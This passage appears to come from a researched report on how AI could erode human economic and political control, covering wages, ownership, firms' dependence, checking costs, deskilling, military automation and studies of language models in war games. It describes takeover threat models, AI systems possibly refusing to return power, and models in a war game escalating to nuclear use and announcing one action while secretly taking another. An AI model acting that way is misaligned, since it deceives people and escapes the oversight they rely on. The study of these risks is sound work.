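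L is labour, K is physical capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. AGIs count as labour because they can do whatever workers do. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, Y, which is aY/L. If a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, wages would fall by 60% if AGIs made the labour force ten times as large and nothing else changed. If capital also grew tenfold, they would fall by only 21%. But land can't grow, so if labour and capital both grew a thousandfold, wages would halve unless better technology made up for it. Korinek and Suh get a similar result when they add a fixed supply of minerals to their model.

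Technology has more than offset the downward pressure on wages since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks AGI might speed up innovation enough to keep wages rising for years, but not forever, because technology has physical limits. If productivity grew by just 1% a year, after 30,000 years it would have grown about 10¹²⁹-fold, a number larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a convincing argument that growth must end some day, but it doesn't show that growth will end in the next 100 years. For wages to fall below subsistence in that time, either AI would have to exhaust most possible improvements very quickly, or AGIs would have to multiply much faster than the factories and railways they need to be productive. Barnett considers the second plausible, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network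 would be a huge task.

Wages could stay below subsistence because machines don't need to eat. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages too low to live on led to deaths, which made workers scarcer and pushed wages up again. AGIs would keep working at those wages, and their number would depend on the cost of the energy they use. They might also compete with people for farmland. Solar panels turn about a fifth of the sunlight they receive into electricity, while most crops store 1% or less as food. A field might therefore be worth more to a data centre than to a farmer, which would make food more expensive.

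Automation does not necessarily make land more expensive. In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026), cheaper automated goods raise rents only if people spend less on these goods in total and use the savings to bid for land. If people buy so much more that their total spending on the goods grows, rents fall. This result is tentative because Song used AI tools extensively and notes that the proofs still need a final human check. The model also includes only human bidders for land, while Barnett worries about machines that want land for themselves.

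### Would comparative advantage save people?

Many people reply to arguments like Barnett's with comparative advantage, a classic idea from trade theory. A country or person has a comparative advantage in whatever they give up least to produce, even if someone else is better at everything. On this view, people would always have some work worth doing and would gain from trading with machines.

Trade with robots can make a person better off and still not earn her enough to live on. In an invented example, a robot uses 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity an hour, and in that time it can write ten reports or cook four meals. A person can write one report or cook one meal in an hour. To cook a meal, the robot gives up two and a half reports and the person gives up only one, so the person should cook while the robot writes. She can earn at most 0.5 kWh an hour by cooking, because the robot could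 cook a meal with that much electricity. That is more than the 0.2 kWh she could earn by writing reports, but if her food, housing and other needs take 0.8 kWh for every hour she works, she is still at least 0.3 kWh short.

Robots this cheap would also reduce the part of her living costs that pays for labour, including the labour that goes into her groceries. But her food also takes land and energy to produce, and more robots would not reduce how much of these she needs. If robots needed the same land and energy, her costs could stay at 0.8 kWh or even rise.

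The example assumes that anyone can rent as many robots as they like for 2 kWh an hour. If the number of robots is instead fixed and reports sell for 0.4 kWh each, a robot earns 4 kWh an hour by writing. Using that hour to cook four meals would cost 1 kWh a meal, so the person could charge up to 1 kWh a meal and live on it. She can support herself whenever a robot rents for more than 3.2 kWh an hour.

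AI that works only on a computer is unlikely to stay scarce enough for this. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports estimates that memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of leading AI models at once, or billions of copies of more efficient ones. It also reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Robots are much scarcer. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) points out that this might benefit manual workers for a while at the expense of knowledge workers. The cook in the example might do well until factories made enough robots.

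A cap on robots' energy use would also help her. It would limit how many robots could run, making their time more expensive, and leave more energy for people.

She could also do better if customers would pay extra for a meal cooked by a person. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to keep human, such as the work of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a person if the alternative were good enough. He asks whether parents would refuse far better medical care for a sick child because a machine provided it. The customers would also need an income from somewhere else, because cooks who each lack 0.3 kWh an hour can't make up the shortfall by selling meals to one another.

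### What happened to horses

Machines created work for horses before replacing them. In the nineteenth century, railways carried goods between towns, and horses hauled the goods to and from the stations. Then engines became good enough to do both the hauling and the ploughing. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do some jobs, but few of those jobs earned enough to pay for their feed. The wage models show the same pattern, with machines raising the value of labour until they can do nearly all of it.

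The comparison with horses is much weaker for anything other than wages. Horses owned nothing, so they had no other income when their work lost its value. They couldn't vote to tax tractors or buy shares in tractor companies, and their owners decided how many to breed and which to slaughter. People own the land, the companies and the machines, and they are also the customers. People still keep millions of horses for riding and sport, which shows that a preference for the original over a machine can keep some of a population employed. But these owners keep horses for their own enjoyment, and can afford to because they have other income.

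### Could people live on what they own?

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, but they expect it to leave most people vastly better off. They argue that people also earn money from investments. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a stake in this view, but it is still a reasonable one. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years. At that rate, even someone with a modest share of it could soon be rich.

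However, many people own almost nothing. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. A person can accumulate any amount of capital but has only one brain to rent out. Without redistribution, people who lived only on their wages would gain very little from the boom.

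People who do own capital might also lose their position. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of Europe's wealth and much of its political power. They lost their dominance over the next century or two, in many countries without a political revolution, even though they had seemed well placed to own the factories and railways too. The best returns came from new kinds of business that landowners didn't understand, and founders often built these from small loans and kept the profits. A modern investor can buy an index fund, but these mostly hold companies that are already large, and during an AI boom much of the growth might be in new companies.

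Small losses of this kind add up. Suppose the original owners permanently lose 1% of their share of the economy to newcomers in every round of investment. Their share halves after 69 rounds. If they lose 10% each time, it halves after seven, and faster growth shortens the time between rounds. The newcomers in the Industrial Revolution were human, but in an AI economy they might be AI systems with the right to own property, or companies run by AI that reinvest their profits instead of paying them out.

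This argument is better at showing that people would lose influence than that they would become poor. Many aristocrats stayed comfortable for generations, and 1% of an enormous economy could support everyone very well. AI systems also own nothing at present, so people could prevent much of the leakage by not letting them own anything. But shareholders today often have little idea what a company's managers are doing, and they would find it harder to monitor AI managers that thought faster than they did and dealt mostly with other machines. The shareholders would keep formal authority over the company but have little effective control.

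Ownership would also be worth less if machines stopped trading with people. Growiec and Prettner cite Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's idea that AI could reshape the economy into a "production web" of companies that operate without human involvement. Humans might then have a separate economy on the same planet.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show how people and machines might stop trading without any hostility. Each party divides its money between its own products and the other's. The other's products may be better, but money spent on them may not come back. With two parties, buying from the other is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the benefit from each dollar, and it is always a stable outcome for each to buy only its own products. With more parties, there are stable outcomes in which the weaker ones buy nothing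 from the much more powerful ones and so gain nothing from them. The model is weak evidence that trade would stop, because it fixes the benefit from each dollar, whereas a real seller that had lost customers could lower its prices.

Separate human and machine economies would both need land, energy and minerals, so separation could still harm people. Growiec and Prettner expect that AI might claim the power to make decisions after a conflict with humans over energy and raw materials. A farmer whose land the machines wanted could refuse to sell or name a very high price, but only as long as someone enforced her right to the land. If nobody could stop the machines from taking it, her title would be worthless. Capital can therefore make up for low wages only while people have enough power to defend what they own.

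### Signs so far

Very little of this is visible yet. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, wages would probably make up a shrinking share of national income. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and others, which found that AI development lowers this share across European regions. But the share can fall while wages rise, if profits rise faster. Growiec and colleagues also describe AI's economic impact as disappointing so far, outside a few uses such as coding and telemarketing. They attribute this mainly to the time firms need to reorganise their work.

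Young workers may be affected first. American payroll data show that employment of people in their early twenties has fallen behind in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while older workers in the same jobs have done better. This fits the idea that AI now does the simple tasks that firms used to give to beginners. However, firms also hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive or when they have recently hired too many people. Even if AI is the main cause, a bad job market for beginners in some occupations is much less severe than a general collapse in wages.

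The most dramatic scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* is also fairly mild compared with the models. In it, AI makes the economy 32% larger by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster than they would have. Office workers' wages would still be far above subsistence. Anthropic, which makes Claude, presents this as a scenario rather than a forecast.

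Competition for electricity is easier to see, at least locally. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres of all kinds used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but they cluster in a few places. In Ireland they used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, more than all the country's urban homes, and the grid operator had by then effectively stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. Ireland's data centres do much besides AI, and the companies that own them answer to human shareholders and mostly serve human customers, so this was a dispute between groups of people over how to use a limited supply. The restriction also shows that people can still limit machines' energy use when they want to. Barnett's kind of competition would be much closer if data centres could outbid households for power and nobody could refuse them a connection.

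## How would reliance on AI in business take decisions out of human hands?

A company could keep formal authority over its AI but lose effective control if nobody there could judge the AI's decisions or overrule them without seriously harming the business.

### How delegation spreads

Suppose twelve buyers at a fruit wholesaler decide what to order each day. The firm gives the job to an AI system, which predicts sales better than the buyers do and can reorder every hour. At first the buyers approve each order. Less fruit rots, and the firm cuts its prices by 4%.

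If profit in this business is normally 3% of sales, a rival that matches the new prices without cutting its costs will lose money on everything it sells. Rivals therefore buy similar systems, whatever their managers think of them. Soon the wholesalers' systems are bargaining with the growers' systems every few minutes. A buyer who stopped to review an order would lose the fruit to somebody else, so the firm uses a second AI system to check the first. The buyers now have little to do, so the firm doesn't replace those who leave, and it closes the telephone desk it had kept as a backup. Its directors can still switch the system off, but the firm would then have no other way to buy the fruit it sells.

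*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts something like this across the whole economy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. In this "self-reinforcing dependence", AI starts with emails and office administration, then goes on to supervise departments and run supply chains too large for any person to manage. Once AI sets the pace, firms need more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take charge again. Eventually nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking a collapse, and stopping the machines would "cut off the source of our livelihoods". The paper also predicts that armed forces will become dependent in the same way.

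They support this with reasoning and don't measure how far or how fast it is happening. The pressure they describe varies between businesses. It is strong where margins are thin and the fastest bidder wins, as in the fruit trade. An architect who takes an extra day to think about a design probably won't lose the client, so she can keep making the decisions herself.

### What it costs to stop

Suppose a firm produces $100 million of goods a year, and switching off its AI would cost it 2% of a year's output in the first year and 60% in the tenth. Although the firm would keep the same legal right to switch the AI off, doing so would make commercial sense only if it prevented more than $2 million of harm in the first year, or more than $60 million in the tenth.

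The directors will rarely know in advance what harm the system will do. If they think there is a one-in-ten chance of a fault that would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $5 million, and they should switch the system off in the first year. In the tenth year, they would leave it running even if they were certain of the fault.

A firm's output can fall sharply when it stops using AI simply because the AI was very useful. If AI raised a firm's output from 100 to 250 and the firm kept its old staff and methods, switching off would cut output by 60%, back to 100. Another firm might grow from 100 to 110 with AI, lose its old skills, and drop to 44 without it. That is also a fall of 60%, but it leaves the firm producing less than half of what it did before AI. Either firm might go bankrupt if it switched off alone while its rivals kept their AI. If a whole industry switched off together, it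 could return to its old level of output only if its firms had kept the staff and methods to do so.

Firms also have less disruptive options than switching everything off, such as going back to last year's version, disabling the faulty part, or changing suppliers. These options help only if the replacement doesn't have the same fault. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few companies and a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. If every supplier built its product on the same model, changing suppliers would achieve very little.

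### Cheap work and expensive checking

People could keep control of work they no longer do if they checked it. But Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the scarce resource in an AI economy. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. The "measurability gap" between them is

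Δm = m_A − m_H

Here m_A is the work that AI can measure well enough to carry out, and m_H is the work that people can measure well enough to check. The paper predicts that the gap between them will widen, because computing power is growing quickly while the hours in an expert's day are fixed.

A lawyer who needs 12 minutes to check a contract can check 40 in an eight-hour day. If AI drafts 4,000 contracts a day, her firm must hire another 99 lawyers to check them all or leave 99% of them unchecked.

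A firm may make more money by leaving AI's work unchecked. Suppose one contract in 1,000 contains an error that would cost the firm $5,000. Checking a contract costs $10 but saves the firm only $5 on average, so it won't check. But if the same error would cost its customers another $50,000, each unchecked contract costs them $50 on average. Catalini and colleagues call this kind of hidden cost to others a "Trojan Horse" externality. They call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "runaway risk zone", and they expect competition to push firms into it.

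The firm could have a second AI system do the checking. If that system caught 99% of the errors, only one contract in 100,000 would still contain one. But if it had learned from the same data as the first, it might have the same blind spots and miss all of them. The firm would then have as many bad contracts as before and would wrongly believe they were safe.

People don't have to check everything, though. If the lawyer picks 40 contracts at random each day, she has an 87% chance of finding a fault that affects one contract in 20, but only a 1% chance of finding one that affects a single contract out of the 4,000. Sampling is therefore good at finding common errors but likely to miss a rare, disastrous one. Some work is also much easier to check than to do. A programmer can run a test in seconds on code that would have taken her a week to write. Catalini and colleagues expect that better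 monitoring tools could make human checkers more productive, and that developers could build systems that behave cautiously when nobody is checking.

If human checking of AI output is scarce, people should keep some bargaining power. Restrepo's long-run model, in which growth no longer needs human work, assumes that what machines produce is worth having. Catalini and colleagues reply that people will still be needed, because some unchecked output will only look useful. But customers will pay for human checkers only if they can tell checked work from unchecked work or the law makes firms liable for their errors.

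### Would people lose the skill?

People who check AI's work also need to know the job. Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which firms give beginners' tasks to AI and so stop training the experts they will need later. The weak job market for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI is consistent with this, although it may have other causes. The paper also describes a "codifier's curse", in which experts turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them.

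If a firm stopped hiring beginners but made no other change, it would lose its experts slowly, as they retired. With 40 experts spread evenly over 40-year careers, it would lose one a year and still have 30 after a decade. It would lose their skill much faster if it dismissed them, or if they stayed but got out of practice.

Some of the best measurements of whether experts get out of practice come from doctors. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared procedures done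 without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Fortune (2025) reported that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, who suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. But the doctors may just have been busier, since the study counted 1,382 colonoscopies with and without AI in the second period, against 795 in the first. The number of advanced adenomas they found per patient hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

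A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
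|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after giving up the AI than before using it. The inexperienced group found more polyps while using it, but showed no lasting improvement after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced group's odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their starting level, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study, so it is less likely that the results differ because rival teams had opposite expectations.

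Other evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another colonoscopy study's results reassuring. It is unclear whether a few months of using AI makes endoscopists worse at working without it. But all of these doctors were still doing colonoscopies themselves. A fruit buyer who no longer orders any fruit gets no practice at all, so these studies can't show how quickly she would forget the job.

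People can also lose a skill without losing control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can't navigate by the stars anymore but has satellite navigation. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only when people need that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. For a firm, the important skills would be those needed to notice when the AI was making bad decisions, and these may be a small part of what its staff used to know.

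Knowledge might also decline in society as a whole. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a model in which people put less effort into learning because AI agents give them good answers, and shared knowledge shrinks because it comes from that effort. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI makes them worse off because they learn too little. There can also be a tipping point, since people have to keep learning to maintain a community's knowledge. This result assumes that society will still need human learning when AI is very accurate. If AI could produce new knowledge itself, a decline in human learning might do little harm to output, although it would still make people more dependent on AI.

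### Three ways to lose a vote

Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux of the policy institute RAND try to make the loss of control measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would leave it unable to do so. If five managers choose a supplier by majority vote, any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

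Human disenfranchisement means fewer people take part in decisions. A firm might cut a committee to three managers, or let software choose a supplier. People can lose their part in a decision but keep their job title. In an example from *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), a computer rejects a loan application and the loan officer tells the customer there is nothing he can do.

In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the group that decides. Suppose the firm keeps all five managers and gives votes to four AI systems. A majority is now five out of nine, so there are 126 minimal coalitions, only one of which is entirely human. Without any AI votes, the managers can pass a decision only if all five agree, while the four AI systems, if they vote together, need just one manager. Few firms would formally give software a vote, but a manager who always follows an AI system's recommendation has in effect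 given it her vote.

The third mechanism is agenda control, in which AI selects the options that people see. An AI system might read 200 bids and show the managers the best three. All five voters are still human, so counting votes would show no change. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle mechanism, because people never find out about the options that AI has excluded. Human assistants draw up shortlists too. The managers could test a shortlist by reading some of the rejected bids, if they had the time and could still recognize a good bid.

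In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be one AI system, a group of them, or a human dictator. Measuring the number and size of coalitions is therefore not enough to tell whether AI has taken control, and Moon and Boudreaux also propose tracking who belongs to them.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to return from such a state. The AI systems might not give the power back, people might have lost the expertise to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions at once would be expensive and complicated. He suggests watching how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles.

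The rate at which managers override an AI system is hard to interpret. If they used to reject 20% of its recommendations and now reject 1%, the system may have improved, or the managers may have stopped reading the recommendations. The firm could find out by inserting some bad recommendations and counting how many the managers catch.

### How far has this gone?

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of disempowerment. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, hand over moral judgments, or let AI make personal decisions that should express their own values. Claude models rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a test, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of human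 ratings.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI could seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds together appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

This is only weak evidence that working life is safe. The conversations came from consumer accounts, so they leave out most of what companies do with AI. The study also looked for distorted beliefs and delegated values, which a dependent firm might not have. A programmer who accepts code she can't understand, because she no longer has time to write her own, would probably not count as disempowered.

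Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed. If people like handing over decisions to AI, a firm can't rely on its staff or customers to warn it that it has handed over too many.

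Business adoption is still much narrower than it could be. Catalini and colleagues cite the Iceberg Index of Chopra and colleagues (2025), which estimates that AI already has skills that account for 11.7% of the value of American wages. Skills for which AI adoption is visible account for only 2.2%. Firms have adopted more AI since then, but much of its use has been shallow. The first widely adopted systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. A firm that uses AI this way still has staff who can do the work, so it would lose little by stopping. But managers may underestimate their firm's dependence, because some employees secretly use AI to get more done.

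Firms also reverse automation that disappoints them. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it started hiring people for this work again, and its chief executive admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. But Klarna reversed course quickly, while people who could answer customers' questions were still easy to find, and a firm that tried to do the same after ten years might find nobody to hire.

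### Why AI differs from electricity

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to power grids, which nobody can shut off without causing immense harm. The comparison also suggests an objection, which is that rich societies have depended on electricity for about a century, and losing it would harm them far more than losing AI would today, yet nobody thinks it has taken control of them. The people who run the supply gain power, which is one reason governments regulate them, but everyone else still decides what to use electricity for.

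People who give a job to AI usually want it to make some of the decisions. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination and the car works out everything else, including how to avoid an accident when there is no time to ask anyone. A taxi that needed instructions at every turn would be no use to most passengers. The service is worth paying for because passengers give up some control, so better engineering can't simply give all of it back.

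Bad decisions are also harder to notice than power cuts. If the wholesaler's ordering system agreed to slightly worse deals each month, the fruit would still arrive. The directors might learn about the problem only from reports the same system had written.

Relying on AI to make decisions is more like relying on other people to make them than like relying on electricity. A doctor controls which medicines a patient can get and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Sharma and colleagues point out that the medical profession has responded by training doctors in ethics and protecting patients' right to choose. Companies were once hard to hold responsible too. *The Technology of Outrage* cites the English lawyer Edward Thurlow's complaint that a corporation has no body to punish and no soul to condemn. Legal systems later found ways to punish corporations, and they could make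 firms liable for what their AI systems decide. But these protections took a long time to develop, and firms may adopt AI much faster.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment. People may still have an effective right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The wholesaler's directors would have lost most of the first two. A government could still help them by slowing down the whole fruit market, because no firm would then lose business by taking time to review its orders. Stock exchanges already do something similar when share prices fall far enough, halting trading for everyone, including the fastest automated traders.

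## How would reliance on AI in war weaken human control?

The pressure to hand decisions to AI may be stronger in war than in business. An army that stops to let people think gives its enemy time to act, because nobody can halt a battle for both sides the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone. Losing a war is also usually much worse than losing a contract.

### Why armed forces automate

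Some military decisions have to be made faster than people can make them. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for approval, because the crew may have only seconds to react. A 2021 Seattle Times article, *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*, lists faster decisions among the main attractions of autonomous weapons for war planners.

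The article also mentions keeping soldiers out of danger, probably the hardest reason to argue against. If a robot can carry ammunition along a road under fire, a commander who sends a person instead will have to justify that choice to the person's family. Critics reply that leaders may start wars more readily when they risk fewer of their own troops.

Radio jamming gives armies another reason to let drones attack without human control. A remote pilot needs a radio link to see through the drone's camera and steer it. If the enemy jams the link, the drone will probably miss. A drone that can recognise its target can finish the attack without the pilot. Armies can also connect the drone to its pilot with a long optical fibre, which nobody can jam. This keeps a person in control, but the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

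The number of pilots also limits how many drones an army can fly at once. Flying 10,000 drones takes 10,000 pilots on duty if each drone needs its own, but only 100 people if each person can direct 100 drones.

### From approving each target to giving general orders

Suppose an officer takes 30 seconds to check a target, and her 20 drones together find 120 targets an hour. She has just enough time to approve every strike. If the army gives her 200 drones, which find 1,200 targets an hour, she will have only three seconds for each target unless the army finds nine more officers.

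The army might instead let the drones strike unless she objects. She would still supervise them, but 90% of the strikes would go ahead without her properly checking the target. Eventually she might give only general orders, such as to destroy every armoured vehicle in a valley before dawn. One human decision would then cover hundreds of strikes, and she might not know what the drones had hit until afterwards.

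Killing in war without a commander choosing each target isn't entirely new. Minefields kill this way, and generals have always given orders without knowing exactly whom their soldiers would shoot. An officer who gives broad orders still decides what the fighting is for, which matters more for disempowerment than who picks each target. But she would also lose much of her control over its purpose if AI drafted her orders and selected the reports she read.

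Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect human control over armed forces to weaken through gradual disempowerment. Military leaders will compare human operators with machines that are faster and perhaps cheaper, and refusing the machines may look irresponsible. As AI takes over more of an operation, the operation becomes too complex and opaque for people to oversee.

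### The race as a game

Two rival states each decide whether to keep human approval for their weapons or automate them fully. The table shows what one state gets from each choice, in invented units, depending on what its rival does. The other state faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human approval | 3 | 1 |
| Automate, if the weapons are reliable | 4 | 2 |
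| Automate, if the weapons endanger their owner | 2.5 | 2 |

If the weapons are reliable, a state does better by automating whether or not its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival automates. Both therefore automate and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections alone wouldn't solve it, because each state would want to automate even if it knew that its rival hadn't. Other states would also have to punish a state that automated alone, for example with sanctions that lowered its payoff by more than 1.

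Unreliable weapons change the payoffs because they might attack their owner's troops or start a war that nobody wanted. A state that automates alone now gets a payoff of only 2.5, so if its rival keeps human approval, it does better to keep it too and get 3. If its rival automates, it still does better to automate. Mutual restraint and mutual automation are both stable, and game theorists call this situation a stag hunt.

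In a stag hunt, the states have to trust each other to keep human approval. If p is the probability that the rival will keep it, then keeping it is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) on average, and automating is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Keeping human approval is better only if p is more than two-thirds. A state that thought its rival was 60% likely to keep it would automate, even though both would prefer that neither did. Inspections could solve this by making each state surer that the other will keep human approval.

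### Ukraine, the United States and China

Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones heavily, so both have good reason to automate them. On some drones, a pilot chooses the target and software steers the last part of the flight, when the radio link is most likely to fail. Ground robots, mostly remote-controlled, carry supplies, lay mines and bring back the wounded. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers using only aerial drones and ground robots, but people were operating the machines.

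It is harder to establish how often weapons choose their own targets, because a video of a strike usually can't show whether a pilot or a program picked the target. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) cites activists who say armies have already used drones that can strike independently.

Official policies leave a lot of room for such weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It didn't require a person to approve each target, so an officer who gave only general orders might satisfy it. China proposed in 2022 to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it described these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started, and few generals would want those anyway.

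The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who may set limits on the military's use of AI. While negotiating a $200 million contract, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded permission to use it for "any lawful purpose". According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*, the company argued that today's models are too unreliable to make lethal decisions alone, and the Pentagon replied that private companies shouldn't dictate how the military operates. In February 2026, the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

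The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California blocked the label in March and later ruled it unlawful retaliation. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, considering a different rule, upheld it by two votes to one. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude so that it would not do national security work.

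The case shows that the military depends on AI to some extent, but not that it has become completely unable to stop using it. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was still using it for its bombing campaign in Iran after blacklisting Anthropic. But the Pentagon has also started removing Claude from its work, and it can probably switch to another company's model, which is much easier than going back to working without AI. A supplier's refusal therefore does little to keep people in control of weapons if its competitors will accept the work.

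### Nuclear decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has such weapons.

These promises cover the decision to fire, but AI could still shape the information behind it. A 2022 Pentagon strategy would use AI to interpret information and speed up commanders' decisions, and it includes plans to connect nuclear command systems. Fujimoto and Benz describe a false alarm in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Procedure required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack, but he distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight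 on clouds. If AI replaced people like Petrov, a president could keep the sole right to launch and still have nobody to tell her that a warning was wrong.

### What language models do in war games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They announced one action and could secretly take another. The game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

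In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

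GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline, but in only 17% of those without one. A military that tested such a model only without deadlines might wrongly conclude that it was cautious. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the plot.

Jensen and colleagues got very different results by asking single questions. Their eight models included GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the countries and the wording. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They chose to either threaten or use them more often, from 8% of the time for ERNIE to 23%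 for GLM, both Chinese models.

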